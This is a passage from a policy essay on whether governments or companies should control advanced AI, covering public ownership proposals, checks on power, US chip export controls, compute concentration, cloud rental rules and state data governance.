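Even so, in that scenario Forethought would prefer a government to lead the project, because nobody designed corporate governance to control political power. By default, an AGI built by a company would follow either the company's chief executive or its board. The chief executive could outwit the board, win it over or ignore it. If the board kept control, it would answer mainly to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Democratic governments have much more practice at limiting political power. They would also probably step in before a company built AGI, and a hurried government project might be worse than a planned one.

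Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also reaches a mixed verdict. It ranks a private project, a national project and a project shared among allies on seven qualities. The private project ranks last on legitimacy, security and safety, while the national project ranks last on peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. These rankings are one author's judgement, but they separate legitimacy from the risk of misuse, which supporters of state control tend to treat as a single question. A government may have more right than a company to make a decision and also be more able to abuse that power.

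Belfield doubts the legitimacy of companies partly because they offer little guarantee of sharing the benefits. A national government has a stronger claim to legitimacy, since its citizens can vote it out. But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population, and nobody else can vote in US elections.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic offered a different kind of legitimacy when they promised to develop AI in the interest of humanity. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that market incentives have since led both companies to protect investors' money instead. That may be too harsh on Anthropic, which accepted serious losses when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes. But the refusal also illustrates the problem with relying on founders. In four years, the company could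 have new leaders with different principles, and the public would have no vote on them.

Companies can also use their power to avoid restraint. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. People tend to become leaders of AI companies because they believe in building advanced AI, and they expect to gain enormously from it, so they will probably lobby against any halt. They may also use their companies' models to persuade the public. One AI company apparently funded an AI-written news site that focused on discrediting critics.

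Barnett classifies company influence as reversible and a whole society's dependence on AI as difficult to undo, but he expects each to make the other worse. A company that lobbies successfully can sell its products more widely, and the more voters and businesses rely on those products, the harder it becomes for a legislature to oppose the company. Company influence could therefore become much harder to reverse if a government waits until it is a problem before acting.

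The state itself can come to depend on a few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites figures showing that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The paper is mainly concerned with failures that would hit many customers at once, but a government that buys from the same three firms also has few alternatives if one raises its price or refuses a task, and fewer still if all three do. One Pentagon agency reportedly used Anthropic's best model despite the Pentagon's ban on the company.

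The East India Company is the extreme historical case of company power. By the nineteenth century it had a private army, collected taxes and governed territory (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). The British government took over its rule in 1858, but the people of India still could not vote out their rulers. Moving power from a company to a state makes that power accountable only to the people the state answers to.

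### When states and companies strengthen each other

States and companies can strengthen each other as well as compete. Singh and Reuel sort their dealings into four kinds, based on which one acts and whether it strengthens or weakens the other. European regulation weakens companies by requiring audits and allowing heavy fines. Meta weakened the American state, probably without intending to, when its platforms carried Russian election propaganda in 2016.

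In the other two kinds, both sides can gain. DeepSeek censors answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, as Chinese rules require, and hundreds of products and public services in China use its models. Some of these products and services reportedly form part of surveillance systems for the security agencies. In the United States, the Trump administration removed rules that developers disliked and backed Stargate, a plan for private companies to invest up to $500 billion in data centres.

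Singh and Reuel do not measure how much power anyone gained, and their cases mostly cover the large powers between 2023 and 2025. They also do not follow the effects for long, even though they suggest that a company which helps with state surveillance may strengthen the government at first and later make it dependent on the company's technology. Still, the surveillance example shows that private ownership may do little to protect people, because a citizen watched by a company on a government's behalf benefits little from the legal distinction between the two.

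### The dispute over public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. According to Ma (2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*), the fund would share the profits and let the government block corporate decisions that could harm Americans. President Trump was considering a looser "partnership" that might pay dividends to households. Sam Altman had reportedly suggested a government shareholding to Trump in early 2025.

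David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposed state control of AI and blamed AI companies for making the idea popular by exaggerating the technology's risks. He warned conservatives about a central government AI, which he called "a system with even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior" than a central bank digital currency. He predicted that the government could use it to rewrite history, watch citizens and give benefits only to those who behaved as it wished. He argued that beating China would be a poor victory if the United States ended up with its own social credit system.

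Sacks was describing the worst use of a government AI, and a half-share in several companies would not create one right away. His more immediate worry was a "corporate-government fusion" that he thought was already happening and that public ownership would speed up. This is a good reason to oppose a government stake, and also to worry about the powers the administration used a week later to withdraw Anthropic's models. The government did not need to own any shares to use those powers, and Sacks took its side in that case.

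Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that government control would lead companies to put their efforts into pleasing officials, who would protect them from new competitors. The economist Alfred Kahn saw something similar at the agency that regulated American airlines in the 1970s, and concluded that the only remedy was to abolish it. Thierer also fears for free speech, because officials with influence over a model's design could shape its answers about politics.

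Within a year, the Trump administration acquired shares or special "golden shares" in a dozen companies, and it used its stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. A government that can do this could presumably also overrule an AI company on how its models answer questions.

Some of Thierer's other examples are weaker support for private ownership, because the government put pressure on companies it did not own. The airlines were private, and so are the broadcasters whose licences Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened over their coverage of the Iran war. Thierer answers that public stakes would give officials more ways to apply pressure. He is probably right, but keeping AI companies private would still not be enough to protect free speech. Courts would also have to stop officials from punishing companies for what their models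 say.

A public stake might also make the companies stronger. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, objected that it would turn Washington from a regulator into a profit-seeking investor and encourage "cronyism" (Fortune, 2026). Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suspected that companies welcomed the idea because they expected the resulting favourable policies to be worth more than the shares they gave up. They preferred an energy tax and publicly built AI. By August they were arguing for nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets rejected them.

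The left is also divided on nationalizing AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) supports going further than Senator Sanders. It argues that if executives are right that AI will destroy a vast number of livelihoods, they can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI in order to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a change of owner would not alter this.

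The reply is somewhat persuasive against a fund that only collects dividends, because the fund would earn more as companies replaced more workers. It is less persuasive against a public owner that can vote on how companies use the technology, but such an owner would also have more of the power that Sacks and Thierer fear.

In his October essay calling for nationalization, Ackerman attacks a bill promoted by Anthropic. By his account, the bill would have regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. Other laws would still apply, so the threshold would not permit such harm, but he is right that a company should not choose the threshold alone. He also notes that an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and kept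 working there.

Ackerman's strongest point is that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they have to guess whether such predictions are sincere or a way of attracting investors. Nationalization would let officials see inside, but the public would learn more only if the government chose to publish what it found. If the government classified the project on security grounds, most people would know even less than they do now.

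### What would enforce the checks?

Supporters of a national project can answer much of this by proposing strong checks on the project from the start. Hadshar and Davidson suggest forbidding it to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. It could also publish its risk assessments and let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson think how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. A careful national project could be better than a group of reckless companies with a weak regulator.

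Yet Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a design they think is robust enough. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had become very powerful. A government can drop its own policy and carry on, whereas a company that stops competing may go out of business.

The answer depends on which check on power is considered. A legislature's main check is its control of funding, which would be strong against a project that needed hundreds of billions of dollars a year. This check would be much weaker if the project could earn its own income, which is a good reason for the ban on making money. Secrecy also weakens control of funding. Part of the money for the Manhattan Project went through a secret account that Belfield says the government hid from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice-president.

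Courts are slow and rely on officials to carry out their rulings. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, two federal courts took about half a year to reach opposite conclusions. If AI systems improved dramatically within that time, a ruling might come too late to matter. Auditors can work faster if they are already inside the project, but they need their own computing power and expert staff, and the president must not be able to dismiss them.

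Shared access gives outsiders some power, although the project could cut off that access at a critical moment. Giving others the model weights would be harder to undo. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a leading private developer might be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. A government could impose the same requirement on its own project. Sharing weights would protect against dictatorship, but it would also make theft and misuse more likely.

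The safeguards inside companies are also weak. A board with the power to dismiss the chief executive still needs staff to follow its decision, and those staff may own shares that would be worth more if the board backed down. A company's leaders can rewrite its published safety policy. If a company's AI could do most of the staff's work, employees who resigned in protest would also put less pressure on the company.

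| Check | What gives it force over a national project | What gives it force over a company |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Officials who will enforce rulings against their own government | A government that will enforce rulings against the company |
| Money | Congress, which has to renew the budget | Customers and investors, who can leave |
| Auditors | A law that stops the president from removing them | A law, or the company's own promise |
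| Staff | Officials and soldiers who refuse orders, often under secrecy laws | Employees who can usually resign and speak out |
| Competitors | Foreign states | Other developers and foreign states |

Internal safeguards could fail in a company or a national project, but a company is also subject to a government with police, tax inspectors and an army. Anthropic switched off its two best models within five hours of receiving a letter from the government. No American court or committee could be sure that the president would obey as quickly. A national project would have to share control with other governments to face an enforcer of comparable strength. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* predicts that such partners would demand checks because each would fear losing power to the others.

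Company control keeps this advantage only while the government remains stronger than the companies and separate from them. Officials who depend on three suppliers may hesitate to punish any of them. A president on good terms with a dominant developer may not want to punish it, and could ask it for favours that a public agency would have to record and explain. The president would then have much of the power of a national project without needing Congress to fund one.

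## Does it matter who holds the compute and the data?

A government can have considerable control over AI without owning a developer if it controls something developers need. Chips give it the most leverage, because few companies make them and outsiders can roughly count them. It can use this leverage to monitor a rival's AI programme or to hold the programme back, but doing both is hard because a rival that cannot get foreign chips will train its models where foreigners cannot see. Data gives a government much less influence over other countries than chips do, but much more over its own citizens.

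### Why chips are easier to govern than software

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economic study of the AI supply chain, cites earlier research by Sastry and colleagues that gives four reasons why governments can control compute. Outsiders can detect it because large data centres need a lot of land and electricity. Its owner can deny it to others, whereas any number of people can run copies of the same program. Compute can also be measured, and only a few firms make the chips.

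Analysts usually measure compute in "H100 equivalents", which compare a chip's speed with that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100s.

Akimitsu shows how few suppliers there are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure American competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Ten equal suppliers score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000, and the authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The figures below are from July 2026.

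| Part of the supply chain | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Top firm has 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms have 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms have the whole market | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC of Taiwan has 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML of the Netherlands has 100% | about 10,000 |
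| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China has 99% | 9,804 |

The figure for models comes from a single platform and may not represent the whole market, but the developers that dominate public debate clearly face far more competition than the firms that supply the chip industry. Many of those suppliers are outside the United States, but the US government restricts their sales by claiming authority over products made with American technology.

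China also has leverage through its gallium exports. It began requiring licences for them in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. A factory that needs gallium cannot make its chips without it, but a higher price would hardly matter because gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost. If it made up 0.1 per cent of the cost, a tenfold price rise would make the chip less than 1 per cent more expensive.

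Neither the United States nor China is close to having everything it needs for AI. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that the United States and its allies dominate semiconductors and cloud computing, while China dominates critical raw materials and leads in energy. They rate the two sides as equal in AI models.

### How much compute each country has

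The research group Epoch AI estimates in its collection *Geopolitics of AI* that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. China's share includes chips it makes itself. Its large new data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei chips, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

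Smuggling makes China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two separate estimates of China's total, one from counting chips and one from counting the work they do. They came to about 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

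The gap between the low and high smuggling estimates is therefore about half of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total chip stock. Chips are easy to count at the factory and in a very large data centre, but much harder in between. An arms-control inspector would need better records than the US government has now.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

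In both countries, companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

### Export licences for chips

The US Commerce Department decides who may buy advanced American AI chips abroad, and it has restricted sales to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began considering applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to American customers.

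Supporters of strict controls want to widen the American lead. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, expects compute to be decisive in AI and says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy; the other half is building more capacity at home and with allies.

There is also a safety argument for chip controls. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and many others who favour tight controls believe that AI may soon design its own successors. They argue that if this is dangerous enough to justify slowing development, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Chip controls could slow China without its consent. But as Katzke and Futerman argued, a rival with no hope of catching up has more reason to attack, so a larger lead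 could reduce the pressure to race and still make a crisis more dangerous.

Opponents of tight controls, including Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argue that they push China to build its own chip industry and end its dependence on American technology. Rhodium estimates how much more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. The looser policy would let Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies, while under the stricter one Washington would stop smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraw the H200 licences.

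| Policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chipmakers would do equally well under either policy, the stricter one leaves a much larger American advantage. But if strict controls are what makes Chinese chipmaking succeed, the choice is between looser controls with slow Chinese growth and stricter controls with fast Chinese growth, and the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold in both cases. Under the stricter controls, the United States would then have lost its sales and its influence over China's chip supply without any lasting gain.

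China has reduced its reliance on Nvidia but does not yet match American output. Chinese firms supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell to 55 per cent from the 95 per cent it claimed before US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

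Looser controls may not keep China dependent either. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* notes that Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased its rules. The article treats this as a sign that the controls have backfired. It also suggests that Beijing has decided to become self-reliant whatever Washington does, in which case relaxing the controls would do little for the United States.

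If China succeeds in replacing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, any later agreement would be harder to verify. American officials can demand Nvidia's sales records, but Huawei's are in China, and inspectors would see them only if Beijing agreed.

### The November rule on renting chips

For years a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could rent one in another country. The Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

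- A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Compute becomes significant above a total processing performance of 12 million, at one site or across linked sites. An H100 counts for about 15,800 on this scale, so the limit is roughly 760 of them.
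- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned companies there are exempt.

The rule's threshold is low enough to cover fairly ordinary commercial work as well as frontier training. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data centre in June 2025 already had the capacity of 300,000 H100s, about 400 times the limit.

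Losing this access will probably hurt Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it is cut off completely.

Beijing objected to the rule at once. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and accused Washington of departing from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule did not end the talks, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that month and discussed AI guardrails. But China learned from it that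 Washington would restrict Chinese AI companies days before a summit about restraint.

The rule also made it harder to see who in Washington was in charge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen before. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to protect relations with China. A Chinese negotiator who had spent the year dealing with Lutnick's department would not have been talking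 to the people who wrote the rule.

Rhodium's looser policy would be better for monitoring. If Chinese developers rented from American cloud companies, those companies could see how much compute each developer used and could cut off its access. Washington would learn about Chinese training runs without spying on them. The drawback for China is that Washington could order a cutoff, a risk that has been obvious since June 2026, when a single letter took two American models offline. Beijing would be unlikely to let its most sensitive projects depend on American suppliers, so the monitoring would mostly cover commercial work.

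Allied governments may object as well. CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries limited exports to the Soviet bloc, is a precedent. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that its members mistrusted one another even though conditions were unusually good for cooperation. In one case, Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg broke the rules by supplying the Soviet Union with advanced machine tools. American attempts to punish allies for such violations caused political crises. Malaysia and Singapore are not even US treaty allies, and they have a data-centre business to protect.

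### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

The companies that run data centres are mainly responsible for finding out who uses the chips they rent out. The January rule requires buyers in China to check their customers, including those who rent compute remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The November rule similarly requires data centres in other countries to identify their end users if they serve Chinese companies.

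Such checks are probably the most stabilising of the measures in use, because they produce information without necessarily restricting anyone. ChinaTalk argues that without them, the American government cannot know how China uses rented compute. A cloud company can record who pays, how many chips a customer uses and for how long, without reading the customer's code. Those records would reveal most large training runs.

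Only the US government would learn from these checks, however. Chinese officials would not see what Microsoft's customer records show about OpenAI. For the checks to reassure both sides, Chinese cloud companies would have to keep similar records, and the two governments would have to exchange some of them. Otherwise China may regard the checks as espionage and move its work elsewhere.

At home, the same checks give a government an easy way to impose a common rule on developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. A government that wanted to limit training runs could instruct a handful of cloud companies rather than inspect every laboratory.

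This arrangement gives cloud companies a lot of power over their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it. Amazon's warning to officials preceded the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. A cloud company that reports a customer's training run might be doing its legal duty, helping its own AI business, or both. An independent regulator that received the reports and penalised false ones would reduce the problem but not remove it.

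The law is also unsettled. The November rule regulates the chips in a data centre rather than their rental, presumably because export officials had treated cloud computing as outside their rules. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) describes a bill that would extend export-control law to cloud services. The House of Representatives has passed such a bill, but the Senate has not.

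### Publicly owned compute

Governments also build their own computers, though most are small compared with what companies have. In the United States, a pilot programme called the National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computing power and data. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a larger project, a system called Solstice with 100,000 Nvidia chips, which it plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory.

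The European Union owns supercomputers jointly with its member states. JUPITER, the most powerful, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which gave it roughly 8 per cent of the capacity of the largest company data centre at the time. The European Commission hopes to support up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but expects private investors to pay much of the cost.

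China's central government has endorsed building computing centres across the country, and local governments have led much of the work (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). According to the Tech Policy Press article, much of China's computing power stands idle, so finding uses for the centres may have been harder than building them.

A computer that academics share is unlikely to alarm anyone, because its users publish their work. It could also let outside researchers test companies' safety claims. Solstice, a Department of Energy supercomputer, is harder for a foreign government to interpret because the department also maintains American nuclear warheads. Public ownership will reassure a rival only if the rival can see who uses the machine, and a published list of projects would help more than a statement of peaceful intent.

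### Does self-sufficiency feed an arms race?

Export bans, rental rules and national supercomputers encourage countries to rely less on one another. Frazier (2025) argues in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that this shift toward self-reliance is making an arms race more likely. He distinguishes "strong" AI sovereignty, in which a country has its own data, chips, talent and energy, from a "weak" form in which trusted allies supply some of them.

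His argument begins with a government that regards dependence on foreigners as a security risk. It brings production home, and because data centres and chip factories cost so much, the money goes to large organisations with close ties to the state. Security agencies then have more say over what those organisations build, and military projects crowd out civilian ones. Other countries see this and do the same. The result is a security dilemma, in which each government faces the hostile competition it was trying to protect itself from.

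Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, describes a similar cycle within governments. Leaders who believe they are in a race expand the state's ability to raise money, direct industry and gather data, and these new abilities make them more inclined to see AI as a race. Wang finds this pattern in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore. But all four expanded their state capacity, so the study cannot show what happens in countries whose leaders do not see a race, and its evidence that rivalry causes the cycle is weaker than its evidence that the cycle exists.

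There is also a good case for self-sufficiency. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. A country in that position may feel it has to act before a blockade or a ban takes effect. If it made its own chips, it could wait, much as missile submarines let nuclear powers wait during the Cold War.

Taiwan complicates this argument. Its factories make 92 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, and as long as China and the United States depend on them, a war there would damage both countries' AI industries. If China became self-sufficient in chips, a blockade would threaten it less, but it would also lose less by starting one. A self-sufficient United States would likewise have less at stake and might be less willing to defend the island.

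Self-sufficiency therefore seems bad for arms-race stability and uncertain for crisis stability. The years before a country achieves it may be the most dangerous, when the country is still vulnerable and its rivals can see that they will soon lose their leverage.

Frazier suggests that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5 per cent, into independent funds for health, education and other civilian uses. A government could do this without negotiation. But each country would still be trying to own its whole supply chain, and the funds would redirect only a small part of the resulting capacity to civilian uses.

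### How governments treat data

China has the most ambitious state policy on data. In 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, listed data as a factor of production alongside land, labour, capital and technology. On this view, leaving data unused in separate ministries and companies is a waste. Guidelines issued in December 2022 separated the rights to hold data, process it, and sell products made from it, so a company can earn money from data without owning it outright.

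The National Data Administration opened in October 2023 under the state planning agency to carry out this policy. It promotes data sharing, common standards and markets where organisations can trade data, but it does not put all data into one national database. Other agencies, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China, handle data security and transfers abroad.

American policy has concentrated on keeping data away from rivals. The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) prohibits or restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The limits start at 100 people for human genetic data, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric data, and 10,000 for health or financial records. The rule does not restrict the U.S. government, which can still buy similar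 records from commercial data brokers.

The European Health Data Space, which became EU law in 2025, pools public data under tighter conditions. Researchers and companies will be able to apply to a national body for a permit to use health records, including for training and testing AI. They will analyse the records inside a secure system and take away only anonymous results. The law forbids using the data to advertise or to deny someone insurance, and patients can opt out. Most of this starts only in 2029, so nobody knows yet how well the safeguards will work.

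### Why data is harder to control than chips

An agreement to limit training data would give inspectors nothing reliable to measure. Unlike seizing a chip, copying a dataset leaves the owner with the original, so the owner may never notice. Measuring the volume of data does not help much either, because a terabyte of medical records has a very different value from a terabyte of duplicated web pages.

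Developers can also replace some data with a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether distillation is theft. Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people who know the Chinese developers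 called it one factor among several.

If the American official is even partly right, a country could guard its training data perfectly and still lose much of the benefit through its chatbots. The remedy would be to restrict who can use the models, but developers would lose customers, and the restrictions would be hard to enforce because a distiller can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. The need for chips limits the damage to some extent, because a company that has copied a model's skills still needs compute to train its own model and serve its customers.

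### Does pooling data help coordination?

Supporters of state-led pooling can point to domestic benefits. Hospitals that record illnesses in the same format can contribute to the same study, and small developers can use data that only large ones could otherwise afford. A government could also require every AI developer to report accidents and near misses to one office, so that developers can learn from each other's mistakes.

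None of this does much to improve relations between states. A rival cannot check what a national data pool contains or what the government does with it. If the pool holds health, financial or location data, the rival may reasonably suspect that the government uses it for intelligence.

The domestic danger is more certain. Frazier points out that a state with large stores of financial, medical and telephone records could use AI to detect a social movement before human analysts noticed it. Combining the records matters more than having any one of them. Suppose that in a city of 10 million people, a phone record narrows a search to one person in 1,000, a payment record to one in 100 and a medical record to one in 100. Any one of these leaves at least 10,000 suspects, but if the three are independent, combining them leaves about one.

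Most of the benefits of coordination do not require this power. Accident reports and safety test results describe AI systems rather than citizens, and governments could pool them without collecting anyone's medical history. They are also the data the United States and China would have most reason to exchange, through the channel for AI incidents they set up in September.

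## What arrangements lie between a national project and open competition?

A government can go further than licensing private developers without merging them into a national project. It could build its own AI systems alongside theirs, take shares in the developers, or develop the most capable systems jointly with other countries. Proposals for each of these appeared between 2024 and 2026. They differ mainly in who makes the key decisions about training, access and release, and none would bind China without its agreement.

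### Utility rules and a public option

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Sitaraman and Pascal proposed that the US government regulate AI companies much as it once regulated railways, and build a publicly owned alternative to those companies. They call this combination "public AI". Sitaraman is a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Pascal worked on policy at the White House.

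The publicly owned part would consist of government data centres, models trained in them, and enough expert staff to run both. Sitaraman and Pascal thought existing programmes did not go far enough. The National AI Research Resource relied on AI companies to contribute computing power, and a contractor had built the Pentagon's AI platform on a private cloud.

Private companies would carry on, but under rules about how they treat customers and competitors:

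- Structural separation would stop a company from owning both an essential service and the businesses that depend on it. American law once barred railways from owning the companies whose coal they carried, because a railway could overcharge rival coal companies. For AI, the rule could separate chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers.
- Nondiscrimination rules would make these companies serve all customers on equal terms.
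- Limits on foreign ownership would keep the most sensitive companies mainly in American hands.

Developers would still decide which models to train and when to release them, and the government would make those decisions only for its own models. But the rules would greatly change some relationships. For example, Google, which supplies Anthropic with chips while competing with it, would have to give up part of that business.

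A nondiscrimination rule would probably let Anthropic prohibit mass surveillance, as long as the prohibition applied to everyone. The rule would be harder to reconcile with staged releases like that of Mythos, and a regulator would need to write an exception for them.

Sitaraman and Pascal present all this as an alternative to relying on "national champions", dominant companies that a government leaves alone in the hope that they will beat foreign rivals. They argue that companies with little competition innovate less and charge more, and that depending on them is dangerous. They cite Elon Musk's decision to withhold his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack, and warn that a contractor might withhold AI from the government over a political disagreement.

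The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic two years later was a conflict of roughly this kind. With a capable model of its own, the department could have ignored the company's refusal and would have had less reason to punish the company. Sitaraman and Pascal expect Congress, the courts and the press to watch a public system more closely than a private one, but this closer scrutiny is least likely for classified work.

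Cost is a serious obstacle to a public option. The Department of Energy's planned AI programme had a budget request of $455 million in 2024. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated at about the same time that the computing cluster for the next generation of frontier models would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. A public option on the smaller budget would fall behind, and the government would go back to the companies for its most important work. One counterargument is that even a modest public option is useful, because its staff could judge what companies were selling and the government could do some jobs itself if the offers were poor.

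That reply does not address racing. Sitaraman and Pascal want a competitive private industry, and rules that protect new companies may increase the number of developers trying to get ahead. Their three rules do not limit the pace of development. A government could add a common limit, which in the race models has much of the same effect as a merger, but that would require a separate law.

### A share of the profits or a share of the votes

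Public ownership can mean that citizens receive some of the money, that officials make some of the decisions, or both. The proposals of mid-2026 differ widely on this.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote those shares to block harmful decisions and promote better ones. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

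With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own proposals. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also asks for equal representation on company boards.

OpenAI's offer is much smaller. *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Altman proposed that every leading American developer put 5 per cent of its shares into a public fund. The fund would be modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's 5 per cent would be worth about $42.6 billion.

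The difference in size also affects how much money people would receive. Sanders's fund would be worth $7 trillion, and an annual payout of 5 per cent would give each American a little over $1,000. If the same companies contributed 5 per cent of their shares instead of 50, the payment would be about $100. OpenAI's 5 per cent alone would provide about $6 per person.

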